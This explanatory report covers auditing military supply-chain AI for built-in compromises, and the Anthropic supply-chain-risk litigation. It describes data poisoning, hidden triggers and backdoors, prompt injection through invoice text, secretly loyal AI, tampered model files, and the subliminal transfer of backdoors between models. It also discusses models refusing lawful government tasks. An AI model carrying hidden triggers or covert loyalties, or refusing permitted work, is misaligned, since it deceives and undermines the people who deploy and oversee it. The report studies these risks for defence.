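# Auditing military AI for built-in compromises: provenance, testing, accreditation and continuous checks in defence logistics

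## AI in military supply and how it is bought

Defence logistics is the work of keeping armed forces supplied and their equipment in repair. It includes buying, storing and transporting fuel, food, clothing, medical supplies, ammunition and spare parts, and scheduling maintenance on aircraft, ships and vehicles. Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for this work. They buy much of it from companies that build on other companies' models, data and software, so buyers seldom know everything that went into the product. Auditing for built-in compromises means checking whether such a system arrived with a function or weakness that lets someone other than the rightful user steer it, disable it or spy through it.

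The United States has some well-documented cases. Its Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) supplies the armed services with most of their consumable items, from fuel and clothing to repair parts for weapons. Reece reported in *AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support* (2025) that in March 2025 the agency had more than 55 AI models "in various stages of production, testing and use". That count includes both working tools and experiments, so the individual projects are more informative.

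### What the systems do

The DLA bases everything it buys on forecasts of what the services will order, and that demand is hard to predict. Bella (2026) reports in *Transforming defense logistics planning* that 80% of the agency's five million items average zero demands a year, and that vendors need more than six months to deliver 70% of the items it stocks. The DLA currently forecasts with statistical formulas that each use a single variable, such as past orders, and these leave 20% of items with too much stock and 20% with too little. Using past demand as the forecast is 50% accurate, three percentage points better than the agency's published forecast.

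Machine learning programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and they can use many variables at once. The first machine learning project to change the DLA's planning decisions predicted delivery times. Its analysts used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different sample of the data. Using ten years of procurement records, they estimated that the model would cut the error in predicted delivery times by 32 days. In March 2025 planners changed 165,000 vendor lead times based on its recommendations. They did not accept every recommendation, partly because, according to Bella, colleagues were slow to trust models that are "not easily reverse engineered". In simulation, a separate demand-forecasting model cut over-forecasting by $102 million and raised accuracy by 3.5% on a sample of 50,000 items. The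 agency restarted work on that model in July 2025.

Predictive maintenance means replacing a part when data suggest it is about to fail, rather than on a fixed date or after it breaks. The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) issued an interim policy on this in 2002. Twenty years later, the military services were running pilot projects but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts, according to *Military Readiness* (2022), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

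The Air Force has since moved beyond pilot projects and made PANDA, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, its official system for predictive maintenance. Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA* page describes two methods, one that learns from past component failures and one that monitors aircraft sensors for signs of decline. The Air Force developed PANDA with the software company C3 AI. When PANDA became the official system in 2023, maintainers of 16 types of aircraft used it, and it routinely produced over 30,000 recommendations and alerts, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit*. The quality of those recommendations is harder to establish. In January 2026, GAO still listed as open its requests that the Air Force set measurable goals for predictive maintenance and monitor the results. An air force will struggle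 to notice when a system performs abnormally, whatever the cause, if it has no settled measure of normal performance.

The DLA also uses models to screen suppliers for counterfeit, faulty or overpriced goods. The models had analysed 43,000 vendors and marked more than 19,000 as potentially high-risk, according to the agency's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts. Roberts (2025), in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Illuminate Supply Chain Risk*, credits them with triggering an investigation that ended in a guilty plea from a supplier who had passed off Turkish-made weapon parts as American. But with 44% of vendors marked, much depends on the judgement of whoever reads the list, and one name wrongly added or left off would not stand out.

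Route planning is further behind. Roberts treats it mostly as something AI could do for the agency, and takes the working examples from Amazon and Walmart. The nearest military equivalents are broader planning tools. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reports that Marine planners in the Pacific query several databases and build a spreadsheet by hand to find out whether a unit has what it needs, and that the service is testing a "logistics decision engine" to replace this process.

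Language-model agents are the newest kind of AI in military supply and have spread fastest. A language model learns from vast amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, which enables it to answer questions and write documents. An agent is a language model that can use other software to carry out a task in several steps. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. It then added Agent Designer, a tool that lets staff build agents with "absolutely no coding experience needed", according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* notice. There were 100,000 agents two weeks after the first ones appeared, according to an official cited in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). The same official doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the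 time saved.

Some of these agents are already used in purchasing. Rodriguez's *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support* (2026) describes three that an Army contracting brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, put into service in April 2026. One helps write market research reports, another drafts the statement of what a contractor must do, and the third reviews that statement. A separate Army project aims to fill in a whole solicitation inside the service's contract-writing system, but when the U.S. Army published *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery*, users still had to download the files and transfer them by hand.

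That manual step is a nuisance, but it also means somebody looks at the document. Buyers want fewer such steps. The DLA places about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, and Roberts described the next step as handling orders without having to "kick out for a human to go and fix it", in Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025). This automation does not necessarily involve AI. Roberts said at the time that the agency preferred deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. By September 2026 the agency had nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" running autonomously, as Konkel reported in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (2026). That label may overstate what some of them do. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes DLA bots that staff build to repeat routine office tasks, and the count could include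 some of these.

### Training, weights and access

During training, a program repeatedly makes predictions about past records, compares them with what happened and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. The final numbers, called model weights, determine how the model behaves. A large language model has billions of them. No engineer chose them one by one, so nobody can check the model by reading it line by line as a programmer reads ordinary code.

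Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. A company might take a general language model and train it on thousands of old purchase orders until it writes new ones in the right format. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost, which is why few buyers train a model from scratch. The fine-tuned model keeps most of what the general model learned, including anything the buyer would not have wanted.

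The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, which anyone may download, run on their own machines and alter. The buyer then has a fixed file and can test it for as long as they like. However, developers who publish weights usually don't release the training data, so the buyer can't inspect it.

A hosted model runs on servers operated by its developer or a cloud company. The buyer sends text in and gets text back. Usually, the buyer never handles the weights, and the operator can replace the model without changing the interface.

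### What arrives, and who controls it

A buyer who orders "an AI system" receives a set of components from different sources. The components of a forecasting model are rather different from those of an agent.

| Layer | Who usually controls it in a forecasting model | Who usually controls it in a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The buyer, whose order and repair records do most of the work; suppliers and other outside feeds | The base model's developer, who gathered the text; the buyer adds orders and manuals |
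| Base model | Often there is none, and the vendor trains from scratch with public software libraries | A commercial AI company or a publisher of open weights |
| Fine-tuning | The vendor or the buyer's analysts, who retrain on new records | The contractor or a subcontractor, if anyone does it |
| Surrounding software | The vendor | The contractor, together with the staff who write the agent's instructions |
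| Hosting | The buyer's data centre or a cloud company | A cloud company or the model's developer |
| Hardware | Chip and server makers | Chip and server makers |
| Updates | The vendor, on terms in the contract | The model's developer, sometimes at times of its own choosing |

The data row is less reassuring than it looks, because each new feed gives one more outsider some influence over what the DLA's planning models learn. Bella has good forecasting reasons for wanting to add vendors' commercial data, weather, economic indicators and the services' maintenance schedules. The agency is moving its own data into one cloud environment, and the director of its new AI centre hopes to add data from industry, according to Goulait (2026), in *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*. Roberts evidently sees the problem, since securing the data pipelines that supply the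 agency's models has become a top priority, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DLA CIO*.

The surrounding software matters most with agents, because it determines which databases an agent can open and whether it can send an order or only draft one. Offices can also reuse parts of it. Rodriguez notes that the Fort Hood brigade can share its agents' instructions with other Army contracting offices, which then adapt them. This can spread bad instructions as well as good ones. The brigade's agents run on a platform cleared for sensitive unclassified information. That clearance covers how the buyer's data is handled in the cloud, not how Google trained Gemini.

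The way the Pentagon buys these systems affects how much information it can demand about them. It buys some through conventional contracts and others through "other transactions", agreements that Congress allows outside most of the ordinary procurement rules so that the military can move faster and attract commercial firms. The Pentagon buys PANDA this way. In June 2025, C3 AI announced a $13 million order to extend the system to more aircraft, the first order under an agreement worth $450 million. In June 2026, DEFCON AI, another software company, announced a five-year, $115 million prototype agreement of this type for Marine Corps logistics.

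GovCIO Media & Research reported that Roberts calls contract enforcement the DLA's first line of defence against risky third parties. The defence procurement rules let the agency require a main contractor to hold its subcontractors to federal cybersecurity standards. The clauses that do this do not automatically apply to an other transaction, so the government has to negotiate them in before it signs.

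### Why an attacker might choose supply

A deliberate error would be hard to spot in a forecast with 47% accuracy. If a fifth of items are short of stock in a normal year, a few more shortages will not stand out. Errors are also slow to correct, since an order placed in June instead of March may not arrive until the following year. Many parts are not requested at all in a typical year, and nobody will complain about a wrong stock level for these until someone needs one. Bella adds that swings in demand grow larger further up the supply chain, so the DLA, at the top, already spends much of its effort working out which swings are real. All of this evidence concerns ordinary error, so applying it to sabotage is an inference, though a small one.

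Noisy demand also makes sabotage harder. A small change to a forecast may have no effect if real demand swings by more than that, and planners who distrust the model may overrule it. To do serious harm, an attacker would have to target parts whose shortage grounds aircraft, preferably when those aircraft are needed. An attacker who only wants information has an easier job, because orders for parts, fuel and medical supplies show which units are preparing to move and where. Someone who can read those orders doesn't need to introduce an error that might reveal the attack.

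### An invented example: spare parts at twenty bases

A hypothetical air force with 20 bases buys two linked products from one contractor. A stock model sets how many of each of 12,000 kinds of spare part every base should hold. A drafting agent compares those figures with what is on the shelves and writes the purchase orders.

The contractor trained the stock model on ten years of the air force's repair records. It built the agent on an open-weight language model that another company had published, and hired a subcontractor to fine-tune that model on old purchase orders. Both products run in a commercial cloud, and the contractor sends an update every month. A human buyer reads any order above $25,000, but smaller orders go straight to the supplier.

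A hydraulic pump, for example, might cost $9,000. Each base uses an average of six a year, at unpredictable times, and orders a new one whenever it takes one off the shelf. The manufacturer takes eight months to deliver, so a base has an average of four pumps on order. If requests arrive independently and at a steady rate, the number on order follows a Poisson distribution, which can be used to calculate the chance of an empty shelf. With a stock level of eight pumps, counting those on order, the shelf is empty for about 5% of requests.

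Suppose someone has made the stock model set the level at six. The share of requests that cannot be filled from stock rises to 21%. Each base would then have an unmet request about every nine months instead of about every three years, and a supply officer who saw one would have good reason to blame the manufacturer. Across all 20 bases, unmet requests would rise from about 6 a year to about 26. An analyst who pooled the records would see the increase after some months, but only if someone thought to check this pump among 12,000 parts. The drafting agent would work as intended, ordering one pump at a time to maintain the lower level, and no human buyer would read the orders.

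## What counts as a built-in compromise

In the invented air force, a stock model set the level for a hydraulic pump at six when it should have been eight. An auditor who found this would know only that the level was too low. Either a typing error or a saboteur could have caused it, and the air force would need to respond differently to each.

A built-in compromise is a function or weakness that is present at delivery and lets someone other than the rightful user steer, disable or spy on the system. The definition excludes anything the buyer knew about and accepted, because otherwise every limit a vendor puts on a product would count, including limits stated in the contract.

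### Other ways to get a six

Suppose the contractor's programmer typed in the pump's delivery time as five months instead of eight. A base would then seem to have an average of 2.5 pumps on order rather than four, and a stock level of six would seem to keep shortages below 5%. This accidental defect does as much damage as sabotage would, but nobody chose to target that pump or can turn the error on or off.

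Poor data can lead to the same figure. If the aircraft flew little for much of the ten years in the repair records, the model might learn that a base uses four pumps a year instead of six, and a level of six would again look about right. Such bias can be systematic without anyone intending it. For example, it might always hurt the bases that keep the worst records.

An intruder who steals a password in the seventh month and changes the eight to a six has attacked a system that was not compromised when it was delivered. Access controls and logs would help against this attack, which happens too late for an inspection on delivery to catch.

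An air force can be dependent on a supplier even if the system has no faults. The contractor might go bankrupt or triple its price, leaving the air force with stock levels that grow more out of date every month. This dependence gives the contractor a lot of power, but that power comes from the contract and the lack of alternatives.

Suppose someone at the contractor wanted the bases to run short and deleted a third of the pump's repair records before training. The model learns to expect four repairs a year and sets the stock level at six. This is data poisoning, a form of built-in compromise. Yet the weights could be almost the same as those of a model trained on unaltered records from a decade with fewer repairs, so an auditor with full access to the model might be unable to tell the two apart without the history of the data.

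### Intent, concealment, timing and benefit

A weakness can count as a built-in compromise whether or not anyone intended it, because it lets people in either way. If a programmer carelessly leaves a test password in the ordering agent, a foreign intelligence service can use it just as easily as one planted deliberately. Intent does affect how much a test is worth. Someone who plants a function on purpose will try to get it past the tests, so a clean result is weaker evidence against sabotage than against carelessness.

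If a built-in compromise doesn't require intent, then on a strict reading many agents built on language models are compromised at delivery. A line hidden in a supplier's invoice can trick them into following it as an instruction, which lets an outsider steer them. The exception for accepted risks excludes some of these cases, because a buyer who knows about the weakness and restricts the agent's powers accordingly has knowingly bought a risky tool. A vendor that knows of a reliable way to hijack its own agent and doesn't tell the buyer has delivered something worse than a risky tool.

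A compromise also counts even if nobody deliberately hid it, as long as the buyer did not know about it or knew too vaguely to act on it. The test password, for example, may sit in plain view in a file that nobody at the air force opened.

A compromise counts as built-in only if it is present when the system is delivered, which distinguishes it from a later break-in. Every monthly update and every replacement of a hosted model counts as a delivery, so a system that was sound in January can contain a built-in compromise in February.

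Whether an outsider benefits is the weakest test for a built-in compromise. A saboteur may gain only satisfaction, while an honest error that leads to an order for too many pumps benefits a manufacturer who had no part in it. Control matters here, and profit is at most a clue to who might have wanted the compromise.

### Hard cases

A hidden trigger is the easiest of these to classify. Suppose the stock model works properly until flying hours rise by half, as they might before a war, and then lowers stock levels for forty critical parts. This is a backdoor, and the system is compromised from the day it arrives, even if the war never comes. Researchers have built models with such triggers to see whether tests can find them.

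A refusal that the vendor disclosed is harder to classify, but it is not a built-in compromise. If the contract says the drafting agent will refuse to write orders for landmines, the air force may find this intolerable and buy elsewhere, but nobody has misled it, and its staff can write those orders by hand. This judgement depends heavily on how exact the disclosure is. A supply officer can plan ahead if the contract says "no orders for landmines", but "the agent may decline harmful requests" leaves the officer guessing whether it will refuse to order ammunition, or a pump for a bomber.

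If the same agent, with the same weights, were supplied under a contract without the clause, the supply officer would learn of the refusal only when the order failed to appear. The agent would then be compromised, because the vendor would have decided what the air force's ordering system does without telling the air force. That is steering, even if the vendor's reason is decent. If the vendor never chose the refusal, and it came about as a by-product of training the model to be cautious, it is a defect. The defect becomes a compromise if an outsider can trigger it at will, perhaps by putting the word "landmine" in the small print of a parts catalogue.

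A vendor's ability to change the model remotely is likewise a compromise if the contract doesn't describe it, even if the vendor never uses it. If the contract does describe it, the air force has accepted a dependence on the vendor, but not everything the vendor might send. A monthly update that contains a trigger is still compromised.

The contractor built its agent on another company's open-weight model, which might favour one manufacturer whenever two parts are equivalent. This preference could survive fine-tuning without the contractor noticing. It is a compromise if the original developer put it there, even though the contractor passed it on unknowingly, but a bias if it came from ordinary advertising in the training text. The air force will probably never find out which. It would be sensible to treat an unexplained preference as a compromise until someone shows otherwise, but this only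 sets the burden of proof and doesn't establish where the preference came from.

The last case involves an insider. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe AI systems with "secret loyalties", which appear to serve an institution but actually serve one person or a small group. They worry about heads of state and military officials as well as the leaders of AI companies, and they point out that a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to later systems it helps build. A version in military supply could be quite modest. For example, the air force's head of logistics might secretly have the contractor train the agent to send fuel and ammunition to a few friendly units whenever a certain code appears in a request.

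The definition covers this case only if the "rightful user" is the institution acting by its own rules. An officer who arranges to get round those rules is then an outsider, and the officer's private knowledge is not the air force's knowledge. If the officer counted as the rightful user, there would be no outsider and nothing undisclosed, since this officer has every right to give orders about fuel and may have signed the contract.

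Legitimate secrecy complicates this definition, since armed forces have classified functions that most users may not know about. One workable test is to count a hidden function as a compromise unless someone knows about it who could stop it and who does not answer to the person it serves. An audit using this definition would still pass an agent that is openly loyal to a single commander, which Davidson and colleagues also treat as a danger.

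### How Anthropic became a supply chain risk

American courts have ruled on a dispute over disclosed refusals and a vendor's power to change its model. In March 2026 the US Department of War formally designated Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk. The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

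The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the many approvals Anthropic held before the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, authorised Claude for the highest grades of unclassified cloud work. A month later the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, the terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the department identified no supply chain risk before March 2, 2026.

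The two sides disagreed over the terms for putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models. The department wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. On February 24 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential and compel it to supply the model. Anthropic refused on February 26, Hegseth announced the designation the next day, and the formal determination followed on March 3.

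Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the company's terms amounted to an "operational veto". He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), this was the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

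### The wording of the two statutes

Sections 3252 and 4713 each define "supply chain risk" as the risk that someone may do specified things to a product or system, with specified results. Congress wrote the first definition in 2010 and the second as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| Part of the definition | 41 U.S.C. 4713(k)(6) | 10 U.S.C. 3252(d)(4) |
|---|---|---|
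| Who may act | "any person" | "an adversary" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" |
| What they may do it to | "design, integrity, manufacturing, production, distribution, installation, operation, maintenance, disposition, or retirement" | "design, integrity, manufacturing, production, distribution, installation, operation, or maintenance" |
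| With what result | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate the function, use, or operation" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade the function, use, or operation" |
| Of what | Covered information technology, and the information stored or transmitted on it | National security systems, such as those used for intelligence or command |

Under either statute, the official in charge must also determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The 2018 law normally requires notice and a chance to respond beforehand, with an exception for urgent cases. Challenges under that law all go to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit).

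### The D.C. Circuit majority

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The following summary of the main argument draws on the opinion and on accounts of it.

1. The law covers the risk that "any person", friendly or hostile, may manipulate a product so as to deny its function.
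2. To manipulate means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny means "to decline to grant or allow". Neither word implies a bad motive or secrecy. These are the readings quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by an industry association that backed Anthropic in court.
3. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, as it admits, and on more than one occasion they have stopped the model from doing what government users asked.
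4. Anthropic says it has no back door or "kill switch". But it trains each new version, and the department will need new versions, since it can't use systems "trapped in amber", in the phrase Bot Mutiny quotes.
5. The dispute over the overseas operation left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed, and judges owe it deference in assessing national security.
6. The department therefore had ample support for finding a risk that the statute covers.

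The older statute supports this reading. Congress used "adversary" and "subvert" in 2010, but in 2018 it wrote "any person" and "manipulate". It also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that it did not mean to require malice for the others.

A further, practical argument is that a developer's published reasons do not help a commander whose system refuses a lawful order in combat. Anthropic's contract named two forbidden uses, but the company also trains Claude to follow general principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and no contract can list every situation in which those principles might produce a refusal. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor creates uncertainty about operations when it reserves control over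 lawful military uses.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government was punishing it for its views. The judges relied on the timeline, as the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on military AI throughout 2024 and 2025, and the department responded with a $200 million agreement. The department acted against the company only after negotiations over the contract term broke down.

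The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is also the easiest to doubt. If manipulating a product means controlling how it works, every vendor manipulates everything it sells. Under that definition, the main remaining limits would be the department's own judgement and the written determinations it must make.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the same list and reached the opposite conclusion. Because the words "otherwise manipulate" come after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she took them to mean other intentionally subversive acts that rely on deception. She also read the legislative history as showing that the law was aimed at "nefarious actors". Anthropic wrote its restrictions into a contract and defended them in public. Henderson concluded that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement"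 of limits that the government dislikes.

Her reading explains why Congress listed sabotage, since a law against any sort of control would hardly need to mention it. She also wrote, according to CCIA, that under the majority's reading a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Whoever replaced Anthropic would then have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

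The dissenting judge's reading of the statute still covers a weakness left by accident, because a hostile person might exploit it, but leaves out an honest vendor whose product may not do what the military needs. The obvious remedy there is to buy something else, and no judge in either case said the department could not do that. The department answered that ordinary buying decisions would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, inside products that other companies sell. This is a fair worry, since section 4713 lets an agency bar subcontracts as well as contracts.

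### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had decided the other case a month earlier, on August 27, under section 3252. She held that the statute targets an adversary's covert acts, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Openly refusing a clause could not make Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the government needed some reason to expect sabotage to justify the designation. It gave two reasons at different times, one based on access and the other on trust.

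"Backdoor" in this litigation mostly means a way for the vendor to access a deployed system, though elsewhere it means hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. Once Anthropic hands the model to the department or a main contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic can change its behaviour only by training a replacement. Cloud companies and the department test each replacement, and the department decides whether to deploy it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

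By the end, the government had largely dropped its argument about access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It mentioned an audit of existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions but did not claim that the audit had found any.

Much of the technical account comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The department runs the systems in question and had every reason to contradict him, so its silence is decent evidence, though it doesn't replace a technical inspection. The declaration also covers what Anthropic can do after delivery, not what training may already have put into the weights. Judge Lin noted that many defence software vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. She was showing that Anthropic was not special, but an auditor could reasonably find this the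 most worrying observation in the ruling.

The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, because a company that had been so hostile in the press and had questioned a military use of its product might poison its models. Judge Lin found nothing to connect open disagreement with secret sabotage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to that military use. The day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work. Officials had also not explained what less intrusive measures they had considered. Lin ruled that the department had broken the statute, retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a hearing before acting.

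The best reply to Judge Lin is that she asked about the wrong danger. Michael's memo does mention backdoors, but a department can reasonably fear that a model will fail to perform without fearing sabotage. Even so, section 3252 may not let it act on that fear, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings are therefore compatible on the statutes, but they conflict on free speech, because Judge Lin found that the government was punishing a critic and the majority found that it was ending a contract dispute.

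The majority and Judge Lin also gave different weight to Claude's refusals. The majority treated restrictions trained into the model as central. Judge Lin described refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model, and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She treated the two disputed restrictions as purely contractual, since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the department. Testers could settle part of this disagreement by giving the delivered model the disputed tasks and recording what it does.

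### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that supporters include former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) adds that the majority relied on a dictionary, although Congress's own statements describe a different threat.

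The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted that the full D.C. Circuit would probably take it, because that court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March, and the appeal reached the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, on April 2, according to Anthropic's D.C. brief (2026). For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, but the one under section 3252 does not.

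### What each definition asks of an auditor

The courts ruled on one set of facts, which resembles the disclosed refusal, so most of the legal entries below are inferences from the courts' reasoning.

| Case | Built-in compromise? | Risk under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading? | Risk under Judge Henderson's reading? | Risk under section 3252, as the California court read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
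| Hidden trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an adversary could use it |
| Disclosed refusal | No | It can be | No | No |
| Same refusal, chosen by the vendor but undisclosed | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the vendor meant to deceive | Only if the vendor counts as an adversary |
| Disclosed power to change the model | No | Probably | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Inherited trait that nobody planted | Only if an outsider can exploit it | If anyone can exploit it | If a hostile person can exploit it | If an adversary can exploit it |
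| Insider's hidden loyalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since the insider may not be an "adversary" |

Under the majority's reading, an auditor would look for every point at which a vendor can limit or change what the system does. The auditor would run large numbers of lawful tasks, count the refusals, repeat the test for each new version, and read the contract for terms the vendor might enforce. This work is simpler because the auditor doesn't have to establish motive or secrecy. But almost any hosted or regularly updated model would show some risk, so the auditor would have to grade the risks rather than report only whether one exists.

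Judge Henderson's reading requires evidence of deception. Tests could reveal a gap between what the vendor declared and what the model does, but not whether anyone intended it. To establish intent, an auditor would need training records, internal messages and interviews, much as in a fraud investigation.

Under Section 3252, an auditor would start with the people behind the system, asking who owns the vendor and its suppliers, whether any of them has ties to a hostile state, and how such an adversary could get into the system. An accidental weakness would matter if an adversary could reach it. The auditor could miss a friendly vendor's undisclosed refusal, however much trouble it caused in a war.

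To find built-in compromises, an auditor has to compare what the system does with what the buyer agreed to, and find out who else can trigger or change its behaviour. Before testing starts, the vendor would therefore have to hand over a signed list of every restriction it deliberately trained into the model and every channel through which it can alter the model. The list should go to someone who does not report to the officer who placed the order.

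## Provenance: tracing where a model came from

Provenance is the documented history of a model: its data, its parent models, who changed it, and with what tools. A vendor can list only the restrictions and update channels it knows about. In the invented air force, the ordering agent's underlying weights came from a company that neither the contractor nor its subcontractor has dealt with.

Few buyers have much of this history. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British company Plexal and the Oxford research centre GCSCC, reports that 78% of workshop participants had only limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chains. Only 18 people answered the survey behind the study, so the figure is a rough guide.

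### How a compromise could get in

Anyone who can add, change or delete training records can change what a model learns, as the deleted pump repairs showed. An attacker may be able to tamper with a language model without access to its developer, because developers gather training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In a draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif cites experiments in which about 250 planted documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested.

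An attacker can also replace a model file on its way to the buyer. Some file formats can carry program code alongside the weights, and the computer runs that code when it opens the file, so a doctored model can install malware before anyone uses it. Meiklejohn et al. (2025), in *Position*, list this kind of replacement among the supply-chain risks of open models, and note that attackers have already exploited some of those risks. If a publisher trained hidden behaviour into the weights instead, there would be no malicious code to find, because the file would contain only numbers.

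Fine-tuning lets the subcontractor add its own training examples. The contractor may then compress the weights to run on cheaper hardware, which creates another opportunity for tampering. Sharif cites a 2025 experiment in which malicious changes to compressed models passed all the standard security checks, with a success rate of 88.7%.

The software around a model has the longest record of real attacks. In December 2022 attackers uploaded a package to the main public store of Python software under the name "torchtriton", copied from a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. The package stole data from the machines that installed it. Plexal and GCSCC also describe a 2025 attack on a login package that let intruders run their own code on AI developers' machines. In March 2026, according to Sharif, a compromised package with 97 million monthly downloads intercepted passwords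 and keys for AI services.

A hosting company can run a different model from the one the buyer tested. Sharif mentions providers that substitute weaker models without telling customers, presumably to save money. On the hardware side, malware from an outside supplier infected the chip manufacturer TSMC in 2018. The incident shows that an intruder can get inside a chip factory, but not that an intruder can tamper with the chips.

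The attackers in these incidents used ordinary malicious software, and none is known to have trained a backdoor into a model's weights. Perhaps nobody has done this to a delivered system, or perhaps it has gone undetected. Stealing passwords takes less skill than retraining a model, so a buyer with a small budget should probably secure the software first.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

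Developers often train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, wrote. This method is called distillation. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up traits from its teacher that appear nowhere in the text. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters told a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to choose cats.

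The usual explanation is that teacher and student start as copies of the same model. Training the teacher to express a love of cats shifts its weights slightly, and the shift affects everything it writes, including numbers. Training the student to reproduce those numbers shifts its weights in roughly the same direction.

A student model can inherit a backdoor from its teacher, which would worry an air force more than a harmless preference such as a fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on number sequences from the teacher, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and on none with a male name. For female names absent from the teacher's training, the rate was 20.2%.

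This student was trained on the numbers and also on the probabilities the teacher gave, at each step, to its 32 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). Someone who only buys generated text would not have those probabilities. The team also transferred the backdoor through written numbers alone, in a separate set-up with 4.5 million sequences. The teacher and student shared a base model in both set-ups.

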